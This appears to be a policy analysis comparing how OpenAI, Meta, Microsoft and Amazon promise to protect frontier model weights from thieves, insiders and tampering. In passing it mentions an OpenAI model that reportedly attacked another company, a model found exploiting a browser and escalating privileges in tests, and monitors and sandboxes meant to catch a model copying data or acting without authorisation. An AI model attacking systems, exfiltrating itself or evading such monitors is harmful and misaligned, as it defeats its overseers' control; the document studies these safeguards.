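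OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

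### Whether a new framework has appeared

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it linked the framework's name to the April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

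So Astra reached Critical before the update that OpenAI had expected to make first. OpenAI wrote only that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework, so this is not a clear breach. The rule about halting development is firmer, and whether OpenAI followed it is harder to judge. In OpenAI's favour, it described new controls in August, paused work that fell short of them and delayed its largest run, all before it formally designated the model as Critical. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to specify the controls, but not to publish them in a new framework.

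However, a list of controls falls short of a standard, which would state what the controls have to achieve so that OpenAI or an auditor could find that they had failed. OpenAI published test results for misuse and for the model's own behaviour that at least show what it was aiming for. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published no comparable result in that announcement for attempts to steal the model. Outsiders therefore have some basis for judging whether OpenAI met a Critical standard for misuse, but almost none for theft.

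### Whom the Astra controls would stop

OpenAI named two dangers that Astra's safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It did not list someone stealing the weights.

Some of the new measures protect against theft. On 7 August OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its stricter controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and tightened access to them. Neither text connects these measures to a particular attacker.

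Encryption helps most against a thief who copies stored files but doesn't have the key, and much less against an employee who is allowed to use the key or an intruder who has taken over that employee's account. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so a skilled intruder may be able to take it from memory. RAND's SL4 list includes confidential computing for this reason. OpenAI doesn't say in these announcements whether it uses confidential computing for Astra, which would have been a useful clue about whether it is preparing for attacks by states.

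Most of the other measures restrict what the model can do. OpenAI's August post describes security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", which is almost the reverse of protecting a model from people. Its stronger sandboxes keep model-written code away from other systems. Its monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. They aren't designed to detect an engineer copying Astra, though they might catch the model trying to copy data.

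Some measures that contain models also help protect against theft. OpenAI has isolated its riskier workloads so that a break-in at one point should not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This isolation obstructs a human intruder as much as a model. OpenAI has also reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges and is using its own models to run simulated attacks on its systems. These steps probably make theft harder for everyone, including states, but OpenAI has not indicated how much harder.

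The omission matters because Astra's other safeguards depend on OpenAI keeping the weights from being stolen. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities and planned to widen access for defenders later, but someone who stole the weights could use those abilities without OpenAI's permission. Version 2 warns that a Critical cyber model could lead to catastrophe if someone used it against military or industrial systems.

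OpenAI understandably concentrated on containment in August, weeks after one of its models had attacked another company, but that emphasis has lasted. Its overview *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, has headings on sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring, misuse and incident response, and none on the theft of weights.

### Should OpenAI name its attackers?

Zachary Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, criticised version 2 on this point soon after it appeared. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that the new version was clearly better than the old one but that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". He wanted OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done.

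Stein-Perlman also asked for evidence, such as the results of penetration tests or a statement that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. OpenAI could also report security incidents, which he says it has declined to do in the past; the public learned only later that someone had stolen internal messages in early 2023. He also wanted stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for staff to download the weights. The Frontier Governance Framework partly meets this last request, but not the one about attackers.

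OpenAI has not published a full defence of its decision not to state which level of attacker it can stop, but it could argue that announcing which attackers it can't stop may encourage them. If OpenAI wrote that it was secure against lone hackers but not against organised crime, a syndicate that had assumed an attack was hopeless might attempt one. OpenAI's right to redact details of its safeguards is based on a similar concern.

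Naming an attacker could also give false comfort, because outsiders can verify controls much more easily than a claim that a developer can withstand a certain class of attacker. Attackers' abilities are changing quickly, partly because of models like Astra, so a class chosen in April 2025 might have meant something different by September 2026. On this view, OpenAI is better off keeping its threat models current and private, and sharing them with the governments and auditors who need them.

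The argument for secrecy is convincing for details, since OpenAI shouldn't publish its specific weak points and may need to edit a penetration test heavily before releasing it. It is less convincing for a broad statement of which attackers OpenAI defends against. A foreign intelligence service learns little from reading that a company can't reliably stop top-priority state operations, because RAND has already said publicly that no one can. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published which attackers they plan for without revealing how to breach their systems. The risk of encouraging criminals is more serious, but mainly for companies with poor defences against them, and the public has the most reason to know about those companies' weaknesses.

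Because security claims are hard to verify, there is good reason to publish the controls alongside the attacker, since each helps readers interpret the other. Because threats change, there is also reason to date the statement and revise it. OpenAI could, for instance, write once a year that it expects to stop criminal groups and employees acting alone, and that it aims to slow down foreign intelligence services but can't promise to defeat them. This would reveal no technical detail, and it would let readers see whether OpenAI had raised its aims when a model reached Critical, which they can't tell from "external and internal adversaries".

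## Meta: internal and external threat actors

Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models for anyone to download, so it had less to lose to thieves than its competitors did. That changed in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as primarily an in-house tool for now. The same week, Meta replaced its safety framework with a version that has more on protecting weights. Meta now promises a minimum level of security against "internal and external threat actors". Like OpenAI's "external and internal adversaries", this phrase doesn't exclude any attacker.

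### Security in versions 1.1 and 2

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, though Meta's change log lists it as the initial version. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Both versions sort models into three risk thresholds. In version 2, a model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. It is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if it would be essential to a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce that risk. The table compares the two versions' security commitments.

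| Threshold | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access for "a small number of experts", with protection against hacking or exfiltration; development stops | "Heightened access controls" against tampering or exfiltration, overseen by one or both of two senior officials; development may continue with safeguards |
| High | Access for "a core research team", with protection against hacking or exfiltration; no release | Heightened access controls and other protection against tampering or exfiltration; release allowed with safeguards |
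| Moderate | Depends on how Meta releases the model | Depends on how Meta deploys the model |
| All released frontier models | No minimum stated | A baseline of controls against exfiltration or tampering by internal and external threat actors |

In both versions, Meta promises protection at Critical only as far as it is feasible and commercially practicable, but the versions differ on who may have access to the weights. For example, an engineer testing shopping features for Meta's chatbot could not have a copy of a High model under version 1.1 unless they belonged to the core research team. Under version 2, the engineer might get one after an extra approval, because "heightened" only means stricter than usual, and Meta does not describe what is usual.

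Meta had a practical reason to drop the old limits. They applied to models that it would not release or would stop developing. A small team can manage a model that stays in the laboratory, but running a popular chatbot probably takes many more people.

Meta makes a similar point about development in version 2, where it writes that strictly limiting access to a Critical model's weights is incompatible with active work on the model. It also says it will continue such work only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta may mean that it would strictly limit access until then, which would be about as strict as version 1.1, or that it can't do so because the work has to continue.

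In other respects, version 2 is firmer. Meta now promises to protect against tampering as well as theft, and it names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the officials responsible. Version 2 also covers more models. In version 1.1, Meta defined frontier AI as models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence, which could have left out a model that trailed its competitors. Version 2 includes any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how it compares with others.

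Version 2 is also clearer about how to secure models that Meta has made safer. In version 1.1, Meta planned to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, and the security of a moderate model depended on how Meta released it. Readers could conclude that the weights would need less protection once the model had learned to refuse dangerous requests. In version 2, Meta bases security on the model's risk rating before it adds safeguards. This is better because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

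The new baseline applies even to models below High, but Meta doesn't say which controls it includes. Meta promises the baseline for models "we release", which, read literally, excludes models that Meta uses only internally.

Between versions 1.1 and 2, Meta's promise became firmer in most respects but looser about its own staff. Version 1.1 did not mention insiders as possible thieves, but its access limits would have hindered them. Version 2 mentions internal threat actors for the first time but drops the access limits, which were the most concrete measure against them. The change log describes the new thresholds in detail but does not mention this removal.

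Meta does not appear to have revised the framework again as of early December 2026. It has promised to review it at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

### States as misusers

Meta writes in version 2 that its scenarios for human attackers take into account "both state and non-state actors". These scenarios describe people who use a model to cause harm. Meta doesn't mention states when it describes the security of its weights, so the quoted phrase is not a promise to protect the weights from foreign governments.

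The reference to states also appears in version 1.1, in the same words. That version had a further sentence in which Meta said it had considered how "state level actors" might use or misuse its models. Meta removed that sentence from version 2.

Meta's first cybersecurity scenario comes closest to describing a theft, but it is about stealing an organisation's data, not Meta's weights. An AI system helps attackers get into the organisation's network, move through it, find sensitive data and copy it out, at much lower cost than without AI. The result might be a ransom demand or the loss of a company's most valuable intellectual property. For example, a criminal gang might open an account with Meta and use Muse Spark to steal a carmaker's designs.

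To test whether a model could do this, Meta plans to run it on a simulated corporate network with standard defences. In one example Meta gives, the model would count as High if it completed at least one attack from start to finish within ten attempts without setting off an alarm. Meta would then need safeguards such as training the model to refuse these requests and monitoring accounts for misuse.

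This test provides a good deal of evidence about the danger to the carmaker but very little about whether the gang could steal Muse Spark itself. It doesn't involve Meta's network, and the scenario doesn't specify a team size or budget to compare with RAND's classes.

The biological scenarios are no more informative about thieves. One describes a "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" that produces a dangerous agent. Meta lists doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant field as the enabling skill, which doesn't show whether the group can hack.

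Meta also describes the adversaries it considers when testing its safeguards. For a closed model, they have ordinary access through Meta's API and use prompts to try to get past the model's refusals. For an open model, or one that customers can fine-tune, they can also retrain it. Someone who stole a closed model could retrain it too, but Meta's examples for closed models don't include theft.

### How publishing the weights affects attacker coverage

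Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a state, a gang or a student can download them, so the question of which attackers the developer's security could stop no longer applies. Safety then depends on whether the model could do much harm in anyone's hands.

Meta still releases some models this way. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the card for one of them, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, says it can run on consumer hardware without a network connection.

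Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced version 2, says the framework's standards apply to open and closed models alike. For an open model, security against theft matters only until publication, but until then it can preserve Meta's option to keep the model closed. Suppose Meta plans to publish a model in June, but tests in May show that it could help people make biological weapons, so Meta decides not to publish it. If someone had stolen the weights in April, that decision would come too late.

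Tampering with an open model before release could do even more damage than theft. If an employee secretly trained a flaw into the weights, everyone who downloaded the model would get the flaw, and Meta could not recall the copies. Version 2's addition of tampering is therefore especially valuable for open models, and insiders remain a serious threat even when nobody has any reason to steal the model.

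Meta's plans for a model can also change or remain undecided. Meta launched Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported at the launch that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company offers the model through a software interface and a coding subscription. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the weights are not public and that Meta could not rule out High chemical and biological risk before safeguards.

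A High model of this kind is hard to publish under version 2, because Meta would first have to reduce the risk to moderate even for people who can retrain the model. Training the model to refuse would rarely be enough. Meta's most dangerous models, for which the choice of attacker matters most, will therefore probably stay closed. Version 1.1 had a simpler rule with much the same result, since Meta promised not to release High models at all. But Meta then expected only a small team to handle them, whereas it now runs them as products.

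### What the Muse Spark reports disclose

In version 2, Meta promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, including an overview of how it secures the weights and of its practices "against external or internal threats". That overview could have been a good place to name the attackers, because Meta could adjust the description for each model.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, runs to more than 150 pages and spends less than one of them on security. Meta describes five parts of its approach:

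- It keeps a central inventory of its weights and looks for copies that staff have not registered.
- It scores each saved version of a model for sensitivity, and applies stricter controls as the score rises.
- It limits who can read or change the weights, with several layers of defence.
- A central team watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and investigates incidents.
- Intelligence staff study Meta's adversaries, and their findings guide improvements.

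The inventory directly addresses the risk of a forgotten, poorly protected copy, and the sensitivity scores suggest that Meta does not protect every model equally.

But the section leaves out details that would help a reader estimate Meta's level on RAND's scale. Meta doesn't list the controls that go with each score or say whether one employee can copy the weights alone. It also doesn't mention the "heightened access controls" here, though its High rating of Muse Spark for chemical and biological risks before safeguards should have triggered them.

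Meta also names no attackers there. It refers to "tampering and theft" without repeating the framework's distinction between internal and external threats. Its intelligence staff presumably know which groups are most likely to target the company, so Meta, like OpenAI, probably has a more specific list than it publishes. The overview describes a general approach but doesn't separate the practices aimed at insiders from those aimed at outsiders, so whether it keeps Meta's promise depends on how much detail one expects from an overview.

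Meta's next two reports add nothing on this point. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June for a version that reasons for longer, covers security in two sentences that refer back to the April report. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, does the same.

By July, however, thieves had more reason to be interested. Meta could no longer rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was High for cybersecurity as well. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model solved 92.9% at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. A ransomware gang might have had little use for the April model but much more for this one. Still, a gang able to steal either Muse Spark 1.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have preferred GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 26% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, a harder test, compared with only 0.5% for Meta's model.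 Meta may also have raised the model's sensitivity score and tightened its controls, but it didn't report doing so.

### Meta's assumption that nobody has the weights

Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark depends more on security than the short section on security suggests. Meta writes in the April report that it did not test malicious fine-tuning of the model, because it assumes "a user without access to model weights". Meta makes the same assumption in the June report.

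This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot, since its users don't have the weights. But Meta's best results, like xAI's 1-in-20 figure, hold only while the weights are secure. Meta's chatbot, running on Muse Spark, refused or safely answered 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test that covers information useful for making biological weapons. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the refusals away. They might not need to, because Meta also made a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark for its tests, which was never trained to refuse. A thief who took that version could use it immediately. Meta's results for it give some idea of what a thief would gain.

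The assumption may also have affected Muse Spark's rating. For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines Critical partly as the ability to contribute to a catastrophe before full deployment, including through exfiltration of the weights. Meta had found that it could not rule out a substantial contribution from Muse Spark without safeguards, and a thief would have the model without them. Read literally, the definition could have made Muse Spark Critical, but Meta rated it High.

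The lower rating makes sense if Meta believes that theft is unlikely or that a thief would keep the model to itself. An intelligence service might do so, but an angry employee might leak it. The rating therefore depends partly on which of these thieves Meta can stop, and Meta doesn't specify this in its reports on Muse Spark.

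## Microsoft and Amazon: what two cloud companies promise

Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and run data centres that hold other developers' models. A thief who broke into either company's systems might therefore find Anthropic's weights as well as the company's own. Both companies published safety frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft names the attackers it expects to stop once a model is dangerous enough, while Amazon mostly describes its defences. Neither framework covers a model that the company only hosts.

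### Microsoft's risk levels

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with a later OpenAI document, rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. Each model gets separate ratings for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for help with cyberattacks, and for "advanced autonomy", which includes AI research. Models rated high or critical in any area get stronger security. The table shows the newest version, from February 2026; the original, from February 2025, has the same wording on attackers.

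| Risk level | Security promised | Attackers named | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | "Robust baseline security protection", without details | None | Unclear |
| High | Restricted access, encryption, several layers of controls, simulated thefts | "Most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | SL3, or somewhat below it |
| Critical | "The highest level of security safeguards", mostly still to be worked out | None | Unclear, though the likely measures resemble SL4 |

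Like Meta, Microsoft bases security on the rating a model gets before safeguards are applied. It also starts screening models during training, so it can tighten security before a model is finished.

For high-risk models, Microsoft's wording is close to RAND's title for OC3, "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which suggests that Microsoft aims for SL3. However, RAND describes how strong an attack the system should withstand, whereas Microsoft promises to stop "most" groups. If ninety out of a hundred criminal groups look for easy victims with ready-made tools, Microsoft could keep its promise by stopping only those ninety, even though the other ten are the most likely to go after a frontier model. Microsoft probably didn't intend this reading, but specifying the attackers' budget or team size would have ruled it out.

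Microsoft's promise to defend against insiders is broader than Anthropic's was under ASL-3. Anthropic excluded employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Microsoft excludes no one, although "most" may apply to insiders as well as to criminal groups. Microsoft's examples of security measures are less reassuring, because they leave some insiders with access. For its most capable models, it limits access to the weights to core research, safety and security teams. This blocks other employees, but a malicious core researcher would still have access, and Microsoft doesn't say whether that researcher could copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

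The simulated thefts may be the most useful item on the list. Microsoft says red teams, including outside ones "where appropriate", will imitate the attackers who might try to steal the weights. Like OpenAI, Microsoft has to decide what skills and resources those attackers have before running such a test, but it doesn't publish these details.

### What Microsoft defers at the critical level

Microsoft doesn't say which attackers it would defend critical-level models against. It writes that "further work and investment are needed" before security practices can protect such models effectively. The requirements "will likely include" hardened workstations that closely log users' activity, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. RAND puts such limits at SL4, so Microsoft may have states in mind, but it doesn't name them as potential thieves.

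Leaving the measures open is reasonable, since even RAND's experts couldn't agree on them at this level, but it doesn't justify leaving out the attacker. Google DeepMind keeps the choice of measures flexible and still recommends level 4 for a model that automates AI research. Microsoft gives its critical rating to a very similar model, which can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft could have said that such a model needs protection from foreign intelligence services, and worked out later how to provide it.

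The gap has also become more pressing. Microsoft describes critical models as ones that "may emerge in the future", but OpenAI's Astra already seems to meet one of its critical thresholds for cyberattacks, which is enabling well-resourced experts to carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets. If Microsoft built a comparable model, it would need a standard that it has not published.

As a fallback, Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. For theft, though, that promise depends on Microsoft recognising that its security is too weak, which is hard to judge without first deciding which attackers that security must stop.

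### Microsoft's revision of February 2026

Microsoft's revision kept the wording on attackers but changed some of the text around it. In the first version, Microsoft (2025) listed RAND's report on securing model weights among several sources of good practice. The new version keeps that reference and adds that, for "unreleased model weights" and critical infrastructure, Microsoft uses RAND's security levels as "a benchmark to guide robustness requirements".

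Microsoft doesn't say which of RAND's five levels it uses, so the new sentence doesn't establish whether "high" means SL3. The sentence is also in a chapter on collaboration and standards, separate from the security requirements. The phrase "unreleased model weights" probably comes from California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to explain how they secure them, as the National Law Review reports. Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that the revision's changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so either it was already measuring itself against RAND's levels in 2025 or the new sentence has had little effect on its security.

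Two other changes affect when the stronger protection begins. Microsoft used to repeat its full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities at least every six months. It now does so only after a material change to the model's risk, such as significant fine-tuning, though it still runs a simpler screening test every six months. If outsiders found a way to get more out of a model and the screening test missed it, the model's security could lag behind its abilities. Microsoft also began tracking loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it hasn't yet set thresholds for either, so neither can trigger stronger security.

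Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification. But the *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for a reasoning model that Microsoft AI built from scratch, gives no classification and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. Customers who read only the card won't learn whether Microsoft's promise to defend against cybercrime groups and insiders applies to the model.

### What triggers Amazon's security measures

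Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets one threshold for each of three dangers. A model reaches the first if it would enable someone without expertise to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the second if it would help a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It reaches the third if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

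Amazon applies what it calls Security Measures to a model that reaches any of these thresholds. These are meant to prevent "unauthorized access to model weights or guardrails", because such access could let "a malicious actor" remove or bypass the model's protections. Including guardrails is sensible, since an intruder who switched off a running model's filters could misuse it without stealing the weights. But "malicious actor" could mean anyone from a lone amateur to a foreign intelligence service. Amazon doesn't name a kind of attacker or cite a RAND level, and, like OpenAI at High, it gives the same description for all three thresholds.

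Amazon promises not to deploy a model until its safety and security measures can adequately reduce the risk. This protects the public from users who would misuse the model, but it does less to prevent theft, because a thief can copy a finished model from Amazon's servers before it is deployed. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon doesn't promise to pause development as well.

### Controls on the weights and general cloud defences

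The controls that Amazon lists for its frontier models are more detailed than Microsoft's:

- Models run on Nitro, Amazon's own server design, which provides a form of confidential computing, on isolated networks.
- Amazon encrypts stored model data, including checkpoints.
- To reach any of this data, engineers must belong to the right permission group, use a device that the company manages and log in with a physical security token.
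- Temporary local copies for experiments are allowed, but they must be encrypted.

These controls don't correspond to a single RAND level. RAND recommends confidential computing only at SL4, but recommends keeping weights off laptops by SL2. Amazon doesn't say where its "local" copies may be kept.

Amazon describes these as existing practices and says its measures for models at the thresholds "will build on" them. According to an appendix, the company was still designing the more advanced protections in 2025. Amazon leaves the extra security that a dangerous model would trigger largely unspecified, much as Microsoft does at its critical level.

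Most of the appendix describes Amazon's general security, which protects customers' shopping records as well as model weights. The company checks employees' backgrounds, watches for unusual access to sensitive resources, and runs a large network of decoy servers that attract attackers and record their methods. It also says it has long protected sensitive data from "both external and internal threats". These defences are good evidence that Amazon is a hard target, particularly for opportunistic attackers, but describing them doesn't set a standard for protecting weights that the company could fail to meet.

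Amazon's work on foreign hackers also doesn't imply that its weights are secure against states. Its intelligence team tracks dozens of advanced groups, presumably including some that work for governments, and sometimes helps to take down their infrastructure. If the team learned that a group was launching attacks from a certain server, Amazon could block that server and perhaps prevent the theft of its weights. But a company can track a group closely and still expect to be unable to keep it out.

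Amazon comes closest to connecting this work with its models in a passage on future plans. It says its threat intelligence and insider threat teams are building new ways to track "advanced threat actors" who try to get around the security of AI models. Amazon expects this work to show where it needs more protection, but does not promise that the protection will be enough.

Amazon refers readers to the same appendix in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, a set of answers for an international transparency scheme. The submission covers only Amazon's Nova models, but the company again describes its security in general instead of saying who might steal the models.

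Amazon (2026) released its newest model, Ergo, with open weights on 1 December, so anyone can have a copy without stealing it.

### A criminal group with an administrator's credentials

Suppose a criminal group buys an administrator's login details and tries to copy a dangerous model that the company developed itself. The group has ten skilled members and several months, which puts it in RAND's OC3 category, and it also has some of an insider's access.

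| | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| When the promise applies | The model is high or critical risk before safeguards | The model has reached a critical threshold |
| Does it name this attacker? | Yes, if the group is among "most cybercrime groups" | No, but "malicious actor" includes it |
| Who can reach the weights | Core research, safety and security teams, for the most capable models | Members of the right permission groups |
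| What a login requires | Not specified | A physical token and a company-managed device |
| A second person's approval | Not mentioned | Required for "more sensitive operations" |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Likely at critical | Not mentioned |

Microsoft makes the clearer promise. If this group successfully attacked a high-risk model, Microsoft would have to explain why its security failed against the kind of attacker it had named, though it could still reply that this group was one of the few it never promised to stop.

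It is harder to say how Microsoft would stop the group. An administrator who maintains servers shouldn't be on the list of people who can read the weights, but might be able to add a name to it. Encryption would help only if the stolen account couldn't also obtain the key. After that, much would depend on noticing the intruder in time, and logs can have gaps. Microsoft says in its transparency report that outside researchers found a way to open files through its Copilot assistant without leaving the usual record in an audit log. A second logging system had captured the activity, and after analysing more than 90 million log entries the company found no evidence that customers had been harmed. The case didn't involve model weights, but it shows why a company that relies on detection needs more than one record of who opened which files.

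How well Amazon would withstand the attack depends on whose login details the group bought. A data centre manager's would be of little use, because Amazon gives the people who run its buildings no access to the software on the machines. A cloud engineer's wouldn't help much either, since Amazon says no human can get into a running Nitro server from outside, and outside reviewers have examined that design. The dangerous login details are those of an administrator on the team that develops the model, because Nitro doesn't protect the weights from someone who is supposed to have access to them.

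Even then, a password wouldn't be enough, because the group would also need the administrator's token and a company device. It could try to get around this by infecting the administrator's laptop and waiting for a normal login, but Amazon says it quarantines devices that show signs of compromise and automatically withdraws privileges when it sees indications of risk. Amazon doesn't say whether copying weights counts as a "more sensitive operation". If it does, the remaining barrier would be the two-person rule, and the group would have to deceive or compromise a second employee.

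On paper, Amazon gives more reason to think the attack would fail, but only Microsoft promises a specific outcome against criminals. Outsiders would also find Amazon's controls easier to check, since Microsoft doesn't promise to publish the results of its simulated thefts.

### Models hosted for other developers

Neither framework would cover an attack by the same group on another developer's model on the same servers. Amazon's applies to frontier models "developed by Amazon", and Microsoft says its framework "governs first party frontier model development".

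Since February 2026, Microsoft has made an exception for other companies' models that it substantially changes. It assesses a model that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, or more than a third of 10^25 operations if it doesn't know the original figure. Few adaptations are likely to be this large. If Microsoft adjusted a partner's model for legal work using a hundredth of the original computing power, the framework would not cover the adjusted model. It would not cover an unmodified one either.

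The models most attractive to thieves in a cloud company's data centres may belong to another company. In Amazon's tests on tasks from its businesses, Ergo scored 65.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Microsoft offers its customers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers the more powerful Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, its service for running models. When someone sends Fable 5 a harmful request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead, but a thief could run Fable 5 without that safeguard.

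Amazon makes some claims outside its framework about hosted weights. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of the company's goals was for the infrastructure operator to have "no ability to access" customers' AI data, including model weights. That goal specifically concerns Amazon's own staff as potential attackers. Meeting it would help a developer that rents Amazon's machines, but it wouldn't protect against a gang that steals the login details of the developer's engineers.

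Bedrock works differently, because Amazon runs the models itself. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that the models run in a Bedrock account that their developers can't enter. This protects the privacy of customers' questions, but a developer such as Anthropic can't watch over its own weights there and has to rely on Amazon. Mantle, the newer system behind Bedrock, gives Amazon's operators no technical means of seeing customers' data. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle also has "industry-leading" protection for model weights, but she doesn't say what this consists of or whom it would stop. The adversaries in her post are people who would misuse Fable 5 through Bedrock, and the defences against them are the model's guardrails.

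Microsoft has long left this subject to its partners. In its response to the UK's AI summit, Microsoft (2023) said its own deployment work built on OpenAI's practices, and referred readers elsewhere for a full account of the practices that apply to OpenAI's models.

This division of labour makes some sense because the developer knows best how dangerous its model is, and two public promises about the same weights could conflict. Hosted models probably get many of the same defences as the cloud companies' own models, since they share infrastructure, and contracts between host and developer may contain stricter terms than either publishes. But a developer can't keep a promise to prevent theft on its own if another company holds a copy of the weights. Anthropic acknowledges this in a paper on confidential computing, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, which lists guarantees that a service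 provider would have to give. These include isolated hardware, restricted access for the provider's operators and cryptographic proof of which software is running. Amazon says that Nitro provides some of these protections, but doesn't promise them in its framework to the developers whose models it hosts.

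## Insiders and the model itself as attackers

Some of a developer's staff need access to model weights to do their jobs, so keeping strangers out is not enough. Nearly every developer discussed so far mentions insiders or internal threats, but these terms cover several kinds of people, and a defence that stops one kind may do little against another.

A careless employee means no harm but makes a theft easier, for example by installing infected software. A malicious employee acting alone has a grudge or a cause but no outside help. An employee bribed or threatened by a gang or a government may have been honest when hired. An agent placed by a state took the job to steal, perhaps under a false name, and has an intelligence service's support. A senior person with wide access could have any of these motives, and may also be able to grant themselves exceptions to the rules.

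Suppose a company requires a colleague's approval before anyone copies the model weights. The rule would stop most employees who act alone. It would be less effective against a research director whose assistant approves all the director's requests, and it would fail against a state with two agents on the same team.

In the table, a general reference to insiders counts as covering a malicious employee who acts alone, because that is the most natural meaning of the word.

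| Developer | Words used | Clearly covers | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, level 2+ | "Insider threats" | A malicious employee acting alone | Nobody explicitly | Careless, bribed, state-placed and senior staff |
| OpenAI | "Internal adversaries", "insider threats" | A malicious employee or contractor acting alone | Nobody explicitly | Bribed, state-placed and senior staff; careless staff receive training |
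| Meta | "Internal" threat actors | A malicious employee acting alone | Nobody explicitly | Careless, bribed, state-placed and senior staff |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 to February 2026 | "Basic insider risk" | A malicious employee without access to systems that process the weights | Anyone with that access, however senior; anyone a state has compromised | Careless staff, since the lists concern attempts at theft |
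| Microsoft, high-risk models | "Insider threats" | A malicious employee acting alone | Nobody explicitly | Which insiders fall outside "most", if that word applies to them |
| xAI, June 2026 | Insiders and state-sponsored actors | A malicious employee acting alone; a state's agent, who fits both terms | Nobody explicitly | How far "insiders" extends beyond these two |
| Amazon | "A malicious actor" | Anyone who intends harm, though it does not single out insiders | Careless staff, if read literally | How strong an insider it expects to stop |

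Only Anthropic said which insiders it planned to stop and which it did not. This made its policy look narrower than the others, but readers could see that it did not plan to stop a researcher with daily access to the weights. The other companies may be no better at stopping that researcher.

Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan highlights insider risk as a major concern, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions dedicated insider-risk programmes. But the existence of these programmes doesn't show whether they could catch a trained spy or only a disgruntled engineer.

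Google's examples of level 2+ measures suggest it has more than employees acting alone in mind. Identity checks are most useful against someone using a false name, as a planted agent might, and a dedicated insider risk team could notice an employee behaving differently after taking a bribe. But Google doesn't claim these measures would stop a state's agent, and the only outsiders it names at this level are non-state actors.

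A definition can also easily leave out people with wide access by accident. In its glossary, Google DeepMind describes security mitigations as preventing theft or alteration of the weights "by unauthorized actors". A senior researcher with permission to read the weights is, in one sense, authorised. Google surely means to include researchers who abuse that permission, but referring to unauthorised actions would be clearer.

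### Two passages on insiders in Google DeepMind's framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework seems to contradict itself about insiders. It recommends level 2+, which includes extra measures against insider threats, at all three misuse thresholds. But it says that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, "effectively" address the risk of insider misuse at those thresholds, and that Google needs no additional mitigations at this stage.

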